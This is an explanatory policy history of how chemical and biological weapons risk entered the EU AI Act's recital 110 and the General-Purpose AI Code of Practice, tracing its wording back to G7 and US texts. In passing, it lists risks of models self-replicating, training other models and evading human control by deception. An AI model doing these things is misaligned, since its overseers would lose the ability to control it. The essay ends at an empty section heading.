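# How chemical and biological risk entered the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice

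## The AI Act, the Code of Practice and the meaning of CBRN risk

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary European Union document that sets out how developers of large AI models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Every company that signs its Safety and Security chapter must always assess four risks. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control over a model, offensive cyber use, and harmful manipulation.

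The articles of the AI Act require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but leave codes of practice to name those risks. For these models, the Act mentions CBRN risk only in recital 110. Recitals are the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles, and they guide interpretation but create no duty alone. The legal weight of the Code's CBRN entry therefore depends on the legal relationship between the Act, the Code and a company's signature.

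### Two tiers of duties

Most of the AI Act regulates finished AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, according to what people use them for. Such systems can be built on a general-purpose AI model, which the Act defines as a model that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different products. Large language models are a typical example. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. A model's provider is the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market.

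Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, and its duties are mostly about documentation and copyright. It does not require providers to assess whether a model could help someone make or use a weapon. Providers must keep technical documentation, covering training, testing and evaluation results, ready for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and for national authorities. They must also give usable information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

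That question arises only in the upper tier, under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*. Providers of models with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
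- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

CBRN risk falls mainly under the duty to assess and mitigate risks, but the cybersecurity duty is also relevant because someone who steals a copy of a model can run it without the provider's safeguards.

### Which models fall in the upper tier

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

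A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. The threshold applies to the total number of these operations used in training, not to the speed at which they are done. A processor doing a million billion operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach it, which is why developers train on thousands of chips at once.

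The compute threshold is a proxy for being at the frontier. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the aim is to capture the most advanced models, which at that time came from a handful of companies. Recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes the figure as an initial one, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. In July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years. In a statement printed with the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would come under the systemic-risk duties. The Commission can change the figure, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25.

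*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider can contest the presumption, but must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it. A model's skill in chemistry, biology or any other subject does not affect whether the presumption applies.

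### What makes a risk "systemic"

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a CBRN risk counts as a systemic risk only if it meets three conditions. It must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", meaning through the businesses that build on a model and pass it on.

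A deliberately caused epidemic would clearly harm public health and security, but the other parts of the definition leave more room for argument. If a textbook or an older, weaker model gives a would-be attacker the same help, it is hard to call the danger specific to the most advanced models. It is also not obvious that one attacker using one chatbot is a case of a risk spreading through a value chain, although every product built on a model with a dangerous capability may have that capability too.

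Because the Code names CBRN risk explicitly, its signatories avoid most of this dispute. Appendix 1 lists the four risks. Under the European Commission's text of the chapter, signatories are to read any unclear part of the appendix in good faith, in light of Article 3(65) and the probability and severity of harm.

### How a voluntary code relates to a binding duty

The Code's legal basis is Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, must aim to have these codes cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The subjects listed in Article 56 include identifying "the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level". That phrase allowed the drafters to write a list of named risks, but it does not specify which risks to include.

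Article 56 also sets few firm rules about who takes part. The AI Office may invite providers and national authorities, while civil society, industry, academia and independent experts "may support the process". According to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, 13 independent experts developed the text with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed common rules of its own, so providers who disliked the drafts could not count on avoiding rules by letting the process fail.

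Providers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Articles 53 and 55 allow this until a harmonised standard appears, meaning a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the European Commission's request. The Act reserves the term "presumption of conformity" for harmonised standards, although CSET uses it for the weaker benefit that signatories receive. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission undertook to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, and promised them a lighter administrative load.

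A provider that does not sign the Code must still meet its obligations under the Act, but it cannot rely on the Code to show that it does. It must instead demonstrate what the Act calls "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Companies can also sign only part of the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and so must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

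Signatories of the Code's Safety and Security chapter must always assess CBRN risk. A company that signs no part of the Code, such as Meta, which said in July 2025 that it would not sign, must still assess systemic risks for any model in the upper tier, but no article of the Act names CBRN risk as one of them. Such a company would probably still struggle to justify leaving CBRN risk out, because it is on the Code's compulsory list and CSET expects the Code to indicate the depth and rigour that regulators will want from companies that comply by other means.

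### The timetable and the 2026 amendment

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act, with no rules for general-purpose models |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 May 2025 | The Act's deadline for codes of practice passes |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, enters into force |
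| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over these models begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 to comply |

For the first year, providers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes the year as a grace period for providers to work with the AI Office. The Commission's powers after that year include demanding information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls.

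The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came six days before those powers. It is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. For general-purpose models, it did not change the threshold, the duties in Articles 53 and 55, or the date from which those duties apply.

The European Union's new wording of Article 56(6) changed the standing of codes. Under the original wording, the Commission could approve a code by a formal implementing act and give it "a general validity within the Union". In July 2025 CSET still expected that step. On its page about the Code, the Commission reports only that it and the AI Board confirmed the Code as adequate. The new wording removes this power of approval. The Commission instead assesses codes, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. It can still write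 common rules if a code proves inadequate.

The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from its corporate group. Little changed for the models themselves, because the Commission already had exclusive competence over them, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms.

### Lower barriers and higher impact

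The term CBRN comes from defence and emergency planning and covers toxic chemicals, disease-causing organisms and biological toxins, radioactive material, and nuclear explosives. AI could worsen the chemical and biological risks in two ways, and a rule that addresses one may miss the other.

One way a model could increase the risk is by lowering the barriers to an attack. Most people who might want to cause mass harm lack the training to do it, and a model that explains, plans and corrects mistakes could replace some of that training. More people could then make a serious attempt, and more attempts might succeed. Specialists measure this as uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with other resources, such as a search engine or a library. A model that repeats what is easy to find gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming. Sceptics add that besides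 information, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill.

The other way is to raise the impact of the worst possible attack. AI could help someone who is already an expert, or a state weapons programme, to design an agent more harmful than any now available. This could increase the risk even if the number of capable attackers did not grow. Concern about this route often centres on biological AI models, which learn mainly from data such as protein or DNA sequences, although a sufficiently capable general-purpose model could contribute too.

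The distinction roughly matches the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Lower barriers mainly raise the probability, and higher impact raises the severity. Lower barriers and higher impact also require different evidence. Researchers can test for lower barriers by comparing novices who have a model with novices who do not, but the results provide almost no evidence about whether the same model would help a leading virologist do something new.

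Official descriptions of the risk have tended to focus on barriers to making weapons. A Commission press release about the Code, quoted by the security professionals' association ASIS International, gives "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons" as an example of systemic risk. Medicine needs the same knowledge, so a crude block on biology would also hinder medical work. The chapter's recitals, in the European Commission's text, therefore encourage methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

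Both worries had reached policymakers by 2023. In 2022, researchers at a small American drug-discovery company had reported that software for designing medicines could also propose thousands of toxic molecules. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. This was a forecast by an interested party, but governments took the subject up quickly. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 singled out models that could make CBRN weapons easier for non-experts to develop. Days later the EU and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which expressed particular concern about AI risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The Commission had written its AI bill more than two years earlier.

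## 2021 to 2023: the dispute over regulating general-purpose models

The Commission's bill of April 2021 had no provision that could have supported a CBRN duty. It regulated AI by use, and helping someone make a weapon was not one of the uses it covered. Over the next two and a half years, the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, and the directly elected European Parliament added duties for the models themselves. Neither named chemical or biological weapons in its provisions on general-purpose models. Their stated aim was to share legal responsibility more fairly between the companies that develop large models and the businesses that build on them.

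### A bill organised by use

In the *Explanatory Memorandum* introducing the bill, the European Commission promised to intervene only in "concrete situations where there is a justified cause for concern". The bill banned a few practices outright. It required "high-risk" systems to be accurate and to have good data, documentation and human oversight. Other systems had to meet transparency requirements at most, such as telling people they were talking to a machine. A system could count as high-risk if it was part of a product already covered by safety law, such as a medical device or a toy, or if its purpose was on a list that included hiring and credit scoring.

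The rules that applied to an AI system depended almost entirely on its purpose. A firm selling software to rank job applicants had to meet the high-risk requirements, but a firm that trained a large language model and sold access to it for no particular purpose did not, even if the ranking software ran on that model.

This made some sense for hiring, because a business puts the hiring tool on the market and the law can hold that business responsible. It did not work for a person who uses a general chatbot to plan a chemical attack. No company offers a product for that purpose, so no company would have had a duty to prevent that use. In the memorandum, the Commission listed its aims as safety, fundamental rights, legal certainty, effective enforcement and a single market for AI, and did not include chemical and biological weapons among them.

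### The Council starts before ChatGPT

The EU's work on general-purpose AI began before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, though the launch is the usual explanation for what changed. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports that member states discussed a text on such systems on 17 May 2022, drafted by France, which then held the Council's rotating presidency. ChatGPT does account for the urgency of 2023. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, writes that the spread of generative AI, especially after ChatGPT's launch, spurred the EU to add duties for model providers.

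The member states' ambassadors unanimously cleared the Czech presidency's final version on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT appeared, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Ministers adopted it on 6 December, as the Council announced in *General Approach on AI Act* (2022).

The Council defined "general purpose AI systems" as systems that their provider intends for generally applicable functions such as speech recognition, translation or answering questions. Its new Article 4b would require providers to meet the high-risk requirements if their systems might be used as high-risk systems or built into them. This obligation would apply only after the Commission had adapted the requirements in an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation that gives the member states a say. Providers would also have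 to give businesses building high-risk systems on their technology the information those businesses needed to comply.

Even then, the duties would hardly have covered CBRN misuse. Article 9 of the Council of the EU's text required a provider to identify foreseeable risks "in view of the intended purpose" of its system. For a general-purpose system, the Council redefined "intended purpose" as possible use in a high-risk system, which again limited the assessment to the list of regulated uses. The provider of a language model would have had to consider what might go wrong if a customer used it to screen job applicants, but not whether the model could explain how to make a nerve agent.

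Article 4c released providers from Article 4b if they excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions in good faith. The exclusion did not count if they had sufficient reason to think that customers might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse had to take proportionate measures to stop it, considering its scale and the seriousness of the risks. Read broadly, this duty could have covered a customer caught using a model for weapons work. But it was part of an exception, applied only after the provider learned of misuse, and did not require testing for dangerous capabilities before release.

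The Council also excluded military, defence and national security activities from the Act. This exclusion would have covered a state weapons programme that used AI to design a more harmful chemical or biological agent, but not a commercial chatbot that a criminal could misuse.

Business groups objected even to this version. Before the ministers' vote, BusinessEurope, the federation of European employers' organisations, argued that broad regulation of general-purpose systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach", and noted that the Commission had left these systems out of its own draft. It warned that the rules would cut Europe off from systems using general-purpose AI in high-risk areas, and called for an impact assessment. The Council's text already required one before the Commission could apply the requirements, so part of the disagreement was about whether the assessment should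 come before or after the legislation.

### Parliament's duties for foundation models

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its main addition for general-purpose models was Article 28b, which applied to "foundation models", Parliament's term for models trained on broad data and designed for generality so that others can adapt them to many tasks. The text was published in the EU's Official Journal in January 2024 (European Parliament, 2024).

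These duties did not depend on a high-risk use. They fell on the developer of every foundation model, whether it sold the model, offered it as an online service or released it under an open-source licence. Before release, the developer had to:

- identify, reduce and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that it could not mitigate;
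- achieve appropriate levels of predictability, safety, cybersecurity and "corrigibility" (roughly, how readily people can correct a model), and assess them with the help of independent experts;
- examine its training data for suitability and bias;
- write technical documentation, which it had to keep for ten years, and register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models also had to build in safeguards against content that breaks EU law and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

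Neither Article 28b nor the recitals that explain it name chemical or biological weapons. Recital 60h mentions "potential misuse" without examples. Still, this was the first of the three texts that could have supported a CBRN duty. A deliberate epidemic is a risk to health, and Parliament had made developers responsible for the foreseeable risks of the model itself, so the danger did not have to appear on a list of uses. However, a developer in 2023 could have argued that an attack with a chatbot's help was still speculative and therefore not "foreseeable", and the article did not settle the matter.

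The European Parliament gave other reasons for the new duties in recital 60g. It cited the uncertain evolution and unexpected impact of foundation models, and the position of companies that build on them. Those companies cannot control how the developer makes the model, and Parliament wanted a "fair sharing of responsibilities" to correct the imbalance of power. In a 2023 paper comparing Article 4b with Article 28b, the Council of the EU wrote that both it and Parliament aimed to distribute responsibilities more fairly.

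Parliament left out models that are trained for a narrow set of applications and cannot be adapted to a wide range of tasks, reasoning that they are easier to interpret and so less unpredictable. Predictability is a poor measure of danger, since a protein model could be entirely predictable and still help someone design a toxin.

### What campaigners argued

Biological misuse did feature in the case for binding rules, as one harm among many. In Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Governing General Purpose AI*, a brief from a Berlin think tank written while the Act was under negotiation, Pegah Maham and Sabrina Küspert called a strong AI Act essential and mapped nine risks in three groups:

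| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Unreliability | Discrimination; misinformation and privacy violations; accidents |
| Misuse | Cybercrime; biosecurity threats; politically motivated misuse |
| Systemic risks | Concentrated economic power; ideological uniformity; disruption from overly rapid adoption |

On biosecurity, they argued that models could lower the barriers to producing biological weapons by spreading critical knowledge. They added that someone with bad intentions could misuse a model without building one, either by bypassing its safeguards or by using an open-source, leaked or stolen model. Rules on how models are used would do little to prevent this, but a duty on developers might.

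In their brief, Maham and Küspert classed biological weapons as a misuse risk and used "systemic" for risks from the concentration of the industry and the speed of adoption. The Act later used "systemic risk" differently, for the dangers of the most capable models. CBRN risk therefore had to fit under that term, and difficulties over its definition followed.

The Future of Life Institute also pressed for rules on general-purpose models. In its best-known appeal of the period, an open letter of March 2023, it asked laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories warned of propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation, but did not mention biological or chemical weapons. However, they were addressing laboratories and governments everywhere, so the letter is weak evidence of what the institute told EU lawmakers. The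 Future Society, a think tank active in Brussels, argued in September 2023 for duties that rise with a model's capabilities. The final law has a similar structure, but this does not show that the think tank persuaded the negotiators, who were discussing tiers themselves that autumn.

### The November revolt

By then the Council and Parliament were negotiating a common text in trilogues, closed meetings that the Commission also attends. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reports that the Council and Parliament had agreed on a tiered approach. Under this approach, the most powerful models, those that could endanger public health, safety or human rights, would face stricter controls on data governance and risk mitigation.

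That agreement broke down in November. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's note, attributes the change to pressure on Germany, France and Italy from their domestic AI companies. In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, Bareis cites two such companies, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France. Businesses other than AI developers also objected. In June, more than 150 executives, many from large European manufacturers and retailers, had signed an open letter warning that Parliament's text would harm Europe's competitiveness. Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) reports that Spain, which held the Council presidency, came under pressure to change the approach, and that officials from Parliament walked out of a meeting in protest.

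On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) as a "non-paper", the diplomats' term for an informal document that commits nobody. The three governments welcomed the Act as a whole and objected only to binding rules for foundation models. Their central claim, according to Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), was that the danger comes from how people apply AI and not from "the technology itself". This was a return to the logic of the 2021 bill.

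The governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of duties like those in Article 28b. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. A European governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no penalties at first. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* adds that penalties could follow only after repeated breaches, and that the governments wanted the scheme to follow principles the G7 had recently agreed.

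The governments' reasons were partly legal and partly industrial. They opposed what they called "un-tested norms", and the objection had some basis, since even Parliament had conceded in its recitals that methods for auditing foundation models were still immature. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, gave the industrial reason when he told Reuters that the law should cover only the uses of AI if Europe wanted a place in "the top AI league worldwide". The governments' wish to protect European developers is therefore on record, but the claim that particular companies brought about the change rests on outside accounts.

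The argument for regulating applications rather than models is strongest where a model is harmless until someone puts it to a sensitive use. The same model can write advertisements or rank job applicants, and it seems reasonable to regulate only the ranking. The argument is much weaker for weapons, because the person misusing the model is already breaking the law and will not file compliance documents. There may also be no business between that person and the developer, in which case the developer is the only company that can test for the dangerous capability and restrict access to it.

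Under the three-government plan, model cards had to cover capabilities, so a developer that tested for biological risk might have reported the result there. But the governments wanted the cards to follow "best practices within the developers community", which would have given developers a large say in whether to test for such risks at all. The plan as reported also did not require developers to reduce any risks they found.

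On 29 November Amnesty International urged France, Germany and Italy not to undermine the Act, and its secretary general, Agnès Callamard, called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one, according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). Parliament continued to insist on binding rules in the law itself. On 15 November, three days before the three governments' paper, Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading Parliament's negotiations, had considered the option of taking foundation models out of the text and leaving them to a future AI body and to implementing acts. But he told reporters that delegating the matter was "not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe.

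The Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but, in Taylor Wessing's assessment, weakened the regulation overall. The negotiators had little time because the next trilogue was due on 6 December.

### The December compromise

That trilogue lasted three days, and the negotiators announced a political agreement late on 8 December 2023. They kept binding duties for general-purpose models and divided these duties into two tiers, now in Articles 53 and 55. Only the upper tier requires risk assessment and mitigation. The formal signature followed in June 2024.

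France, Germany and Italy lost on the main point, because the law regulates models directly and the Commission can fine providers that break it. But parts of the law were close to what they had asked for. The documentation duties in the lower tier have much in common with model cards. The law also gave codes an official role, though as a way to show compliance with binding duties rather than as a substitute for them.

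Parliament secured its principle but gave up much of its scope. Article 28b would have required every developer of a foundation model to look for foreseeable risks to health and safety. Under the compromise, a provider whose model falls below the upper tier has no such duty, even if the model turns out to be unusually good at chemistry. For CBRN risk, the compromise placed more specific demands, such as adversarial testing, on far fewer companies.

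The negotiators also delegated more than Benifei had wanted. They wrote the duty to mitigate systemic risks into the law but left the naming of those risks to codes of practice.

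## Late 2023 to mid-2024: chemical and biological risk enters the Act

The negotiators of December 2023 gave examples of systemic risks in recital 110 of the Act, which contains the first mention of chemical and biological weapons in the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The recital begins with broad kinds of harm, such as major accidents and serious consequences for public health, followed by factors that affect the risk, such as a model's autonomy and its access to tools. It then lists eight kinds of risk that "international approaches have so far identified". CBRN risk is second on that list, after an item that covers both misuse and problems of control.

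The recital does not name the international approaches, but comparing its list with the 2023 documents leaves little doubt about where most of the items came from.

### The wording of the CBRN entry

Two documents of 30 October 2023 are the obvious candidates. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is a voluntary code from the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies in which the EU also takes part. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) contains President Biden's instructions to US agencies on AI.

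The G7 code lists CBRN among the risks that developers should look for when they test a model, while the executive order mentions CBRN weapons in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". This means a large model that is, or could easily be made, good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The table compares both documents with the final wording on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page.

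| Part of the phrase | G7 code | White House order | Recital 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" | "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear (CBRN) weapons" | "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" |
| Effect of AI | "can lower barriers to entry" | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" | "barriers to entry can be lowered" |
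| Who benefits | "including for non-state actors" | "for non-experts" | Not specified |
| Activity | "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" | "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" | "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" |

Wherever the two sources differ, Recital 110 either follows the G7 code or leaves the point out. The most telling detail is a missing comma between "design" and "acquisition" in the G7 code, a typing error that merges two separate steps towards a weapon. The same comma is missing from Recital 110 and from the drafts of December 2023 and January 2024.

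The G7 had itself adapted an American text. On 21 July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The commitments, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), include testing new models for "bio, chemical, and radiological risks", such as lower barriers to "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". This version has the comma between "design" and "acquisition" and omits nuclear risk. The same document included a promise to work with allies on an international code of conduct, and three months later the G7 published one with a very similar sentence.

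The phrase in the EU's law therefore goes back to a promise by leading AI companies, including Meta, which two years later refused to sign the EU's Code.

The EU's drafters changed the meaning of the G7 sentence when they shortened it. The executive order focuses on non-experts, and the G7 code mentions non-state actors. Recital 110 specifies no kind of attacker, so it can also cover help for a trained virologist or a government laboratory. The drafters removed "for non-state actors" but kept "including", which now introduces weapons as one example of the activities that become easier. They probably did this by accident, but read literally, the passage is broader than its source.

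The recital is also narrower in that its only example of a CBRN risk is lower barriers to entry. It does not mention the other main concern, that AI could make the worst possible attack more harmful, though the words "such as" allow for it.

### The rest of the list

The neighbouring entries confirm that the G7 code was the source, because all seven of its risks appear in recital 110 in the same order. The G7 introduced its list by asking organisations to "devote attention" to the risks, and the EU's drafts used the same verb until the final edit.

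On cyberattacks, the G7 code refers to the ways in which systems can enable "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use". The recital repeats these terms in the same order. The drafters again removed the reference to AI systems, leaving the ungrammatical "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled". They also dropped the G7 code's statement that such capabilities can be useful for defence. The executive order describes a similar risk in different words, referring to "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many potential targets.

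The entry on self-replication is a direct copy, as both texts mention models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". The July commitments included self-replication but not the training of other models. The executive order's definition includes neither and refers instead to models that evade human control by deception.

The last entry, which is the most distinctive, concerns an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". That odd wording appears in the G7 code and in recital 110, but not in the July commitments or the order's definition.

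Only the recital's first entry, on "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", has no counterpart in the G7's list. It appears to come from the Bletchley Declaration, issued at a British summit on AI safety on 1 November 2023. The recital's CBRN entry does not use the declaration's wording.

The drafters knew the American order, and by 28 November they had copied its definition of a floating-point operation word for word into the EU text. But they used the G7 code for the list of risks, perhaps because the EU had helped negotiate it. European officials may therefore have contributed some of the phrases they later reused, which makes it harder to tell who borrowed from whom.

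*The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the whole AI Act as "inspired by" the G7 code. That phrase fairly describes this part of recital 110 but is too broad for the Act, which the Commission proposed more than two years before the code existed.

France, Germany and Italy had wanted the G7's principles to guide self-regulation, but the final law used the G7's list to help explain binding rules.

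### Eight days in the drafting

Negotiators were discussing a duty to assess systemic risks before any known draft listed CBRN among them. Taylor Wessing reports that the Spanish presidency's text of 5 November already required providers of the most powerful models to make such assessments. On 19 November, after talks had broken down, the Commission circulated its own compromise. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023), this text replaced the term "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models" and provided for codes of practice.

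On 28 November the presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a Council of the EU note with a version of the compromise. Its provisions on general-purpose models do not mention CBRN risk. They define systemic risk as the potential for serious harm to "products, capital and services" and to society, including risks to national security and public health. The phrase "international approaches" already appears, but in a duty on providers to help the Commission develop codes of practice.

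The CBRN passage appears in *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a leaked draft dated 6 December, the day the final trilogue began. The draft contains the complete list of eight risks and a new definition of systemic risk, close to the one in the Act. The new definition refers to "public security", where the earlier one referred to national security. The draft does not explain the change, but it may have made it easier to treat weapons risks as a matter for EU market law, because member states keep responsibility for national security under the EU treaties.

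The passage entered the known drafts between 28 November and 6 December 2023. Someone may have written it earlier, since the November note contained few recitals on any subject. The December draft also has a stray "such" in "international approaches such have so far identified". An earlier version may have continued "such as" and named the G7 code or the Bletchley Declaration.

The public record does not show who proposed the passage. According to a heading on the December draft, bold type marks changes from a "Commission compromise proposal v2". A note beside the recital on summaries of training data credits Parliament with the proposal, but the recital on systemic risk has none. The Commission is a plausible author because it had supplied an earlier version of the compromise and represents the EU in G7 work. Parliament's negotiators, the presidency or a member state could also have suggested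 the list.

Early coverage of the compromise focused on issues other than CBRN risk. The Reuters report *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo, 2023) led with that possible exemption. *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), a summary by the European think tank Open Future, covered the computing threshold, transparency and open source, but not CBRN risk.

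After the political agreement, officials spent January 2024 aligning the recitals with the articles. IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online* reports that two unofficial versions of the full text leaked during that work, one of them 892 pages long. The Council of the EU circulated the final compromise on 26 January, with the passage now numbered 60m. Its drafters had removed "otherwise harmful content" from the recital's examples of harm but left the CBRN entry unchanged. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March. The published law says "pay attention" instead of "devote attention", probably because of routine revision by the institutions' lawyer-linguists, and the comma is still missing.

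### From the recital to the Code

Because a recital creates no duty by itself, recital 110 influences the Code only through a series of other provisions:

1. Article 55 makes the assessment of systemic risks binding but names none.
2. Article 3(65) sets the conditions that a risk must meet to be systemic.
3. Recital 110 helps readers to interpret that definition. It supports the view that a CBRN risk can meet the conditions, and makes it harder for a provider to argue that lawmakers never had weapons in mind.
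4. Article 56(1) tells the AI Office to promote codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". The recital uses the same term and gives CBRN risk as something those approaches have identified.
5. Article 56(2) gives the drafters of a code a legal basis for a list of risks.
6. A provider that signs the resulting code undertakes to assess the risks on that list.

The connection is weakest at the recital and at Article 56(1). In the recital, lawmakers reported a concern that others had identified, but did not declare that every CBRN risk is systemic. Article 56(1) requires only that international approaches be taken into account, which leaves room to consider them and decide against them. That instruction is also addressed to the AI Office, although independent experts drafted the Code.

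Those experts nevertheless treated it as relevant to their own work. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they cited Article 56(1) when listing international approaches among their influences. CSIS notes that the first draft referred to the principle several times.

In November 2024, IEU Monitoring (2024) published a set of questions and answers, apparently the Commission's own, that cites recital 110 for the example of lower barriers but omits the recital's attribution to international approaches.

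However, the recital only partly explains the Code's final list. It gives CBRN risk no priority over bias, disinformation or self-replication, whereas the Code requires every signatory to assess only four named risks. The recital gave the drafters good grounds to consider CBRN risk, but they still had to choose which risks would be compulsory.

Work on the Code was still under way when President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). This removed an American precedent but did not affect the recital, which is part of EU law and took its wording from the G7.

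### Biological sequences in Annex XIII

One other reference in the Act bears on biological risk. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider when deciding whether to place an individual model in the upper tier. One criterion is the kinds of data a model takes in and produces, with "biological sequences" given as an example. These are strings of letters that represent the order of the building blocks in DNA, RNA or proteins.

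This example entered the drafts in the same eight days as the CBRN passage. In the Council of the EU note of 28 November, the annex had only three criteria: the size of the model or its data, the cost of training, and performance on benchmarks. The leaked draft of 6 December had a much longer list, including biological sequences. The draft did not show who proposed this addition either.

The American order may have suggested the two words in the annex. It set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models, but only 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* describes the order's call for a study of the risks from generative models trained on biological data. The EU's drafters had already copied one definition from the order, so they could easily have seen its biological provisions too. Still, two words are much weaker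 evidence of borrowing than the long matching passages in recital 110.

The EU's version also has a much smaller legal effect. The AI Act does not set a lower computing threshold for models that work with biological data. Annex XIII does not create a presumption based on such data either, although it presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

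The Commission could apply the criterion to a general-purpose model that was trained with relatively little computation but is unusually capable with genetic data. It would still have to show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII applies only to general-purpose models, so a tool that can only design proteins may fall outside it.

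## Autumn 2024: who drafted the Code and what biosecurity expertise they had

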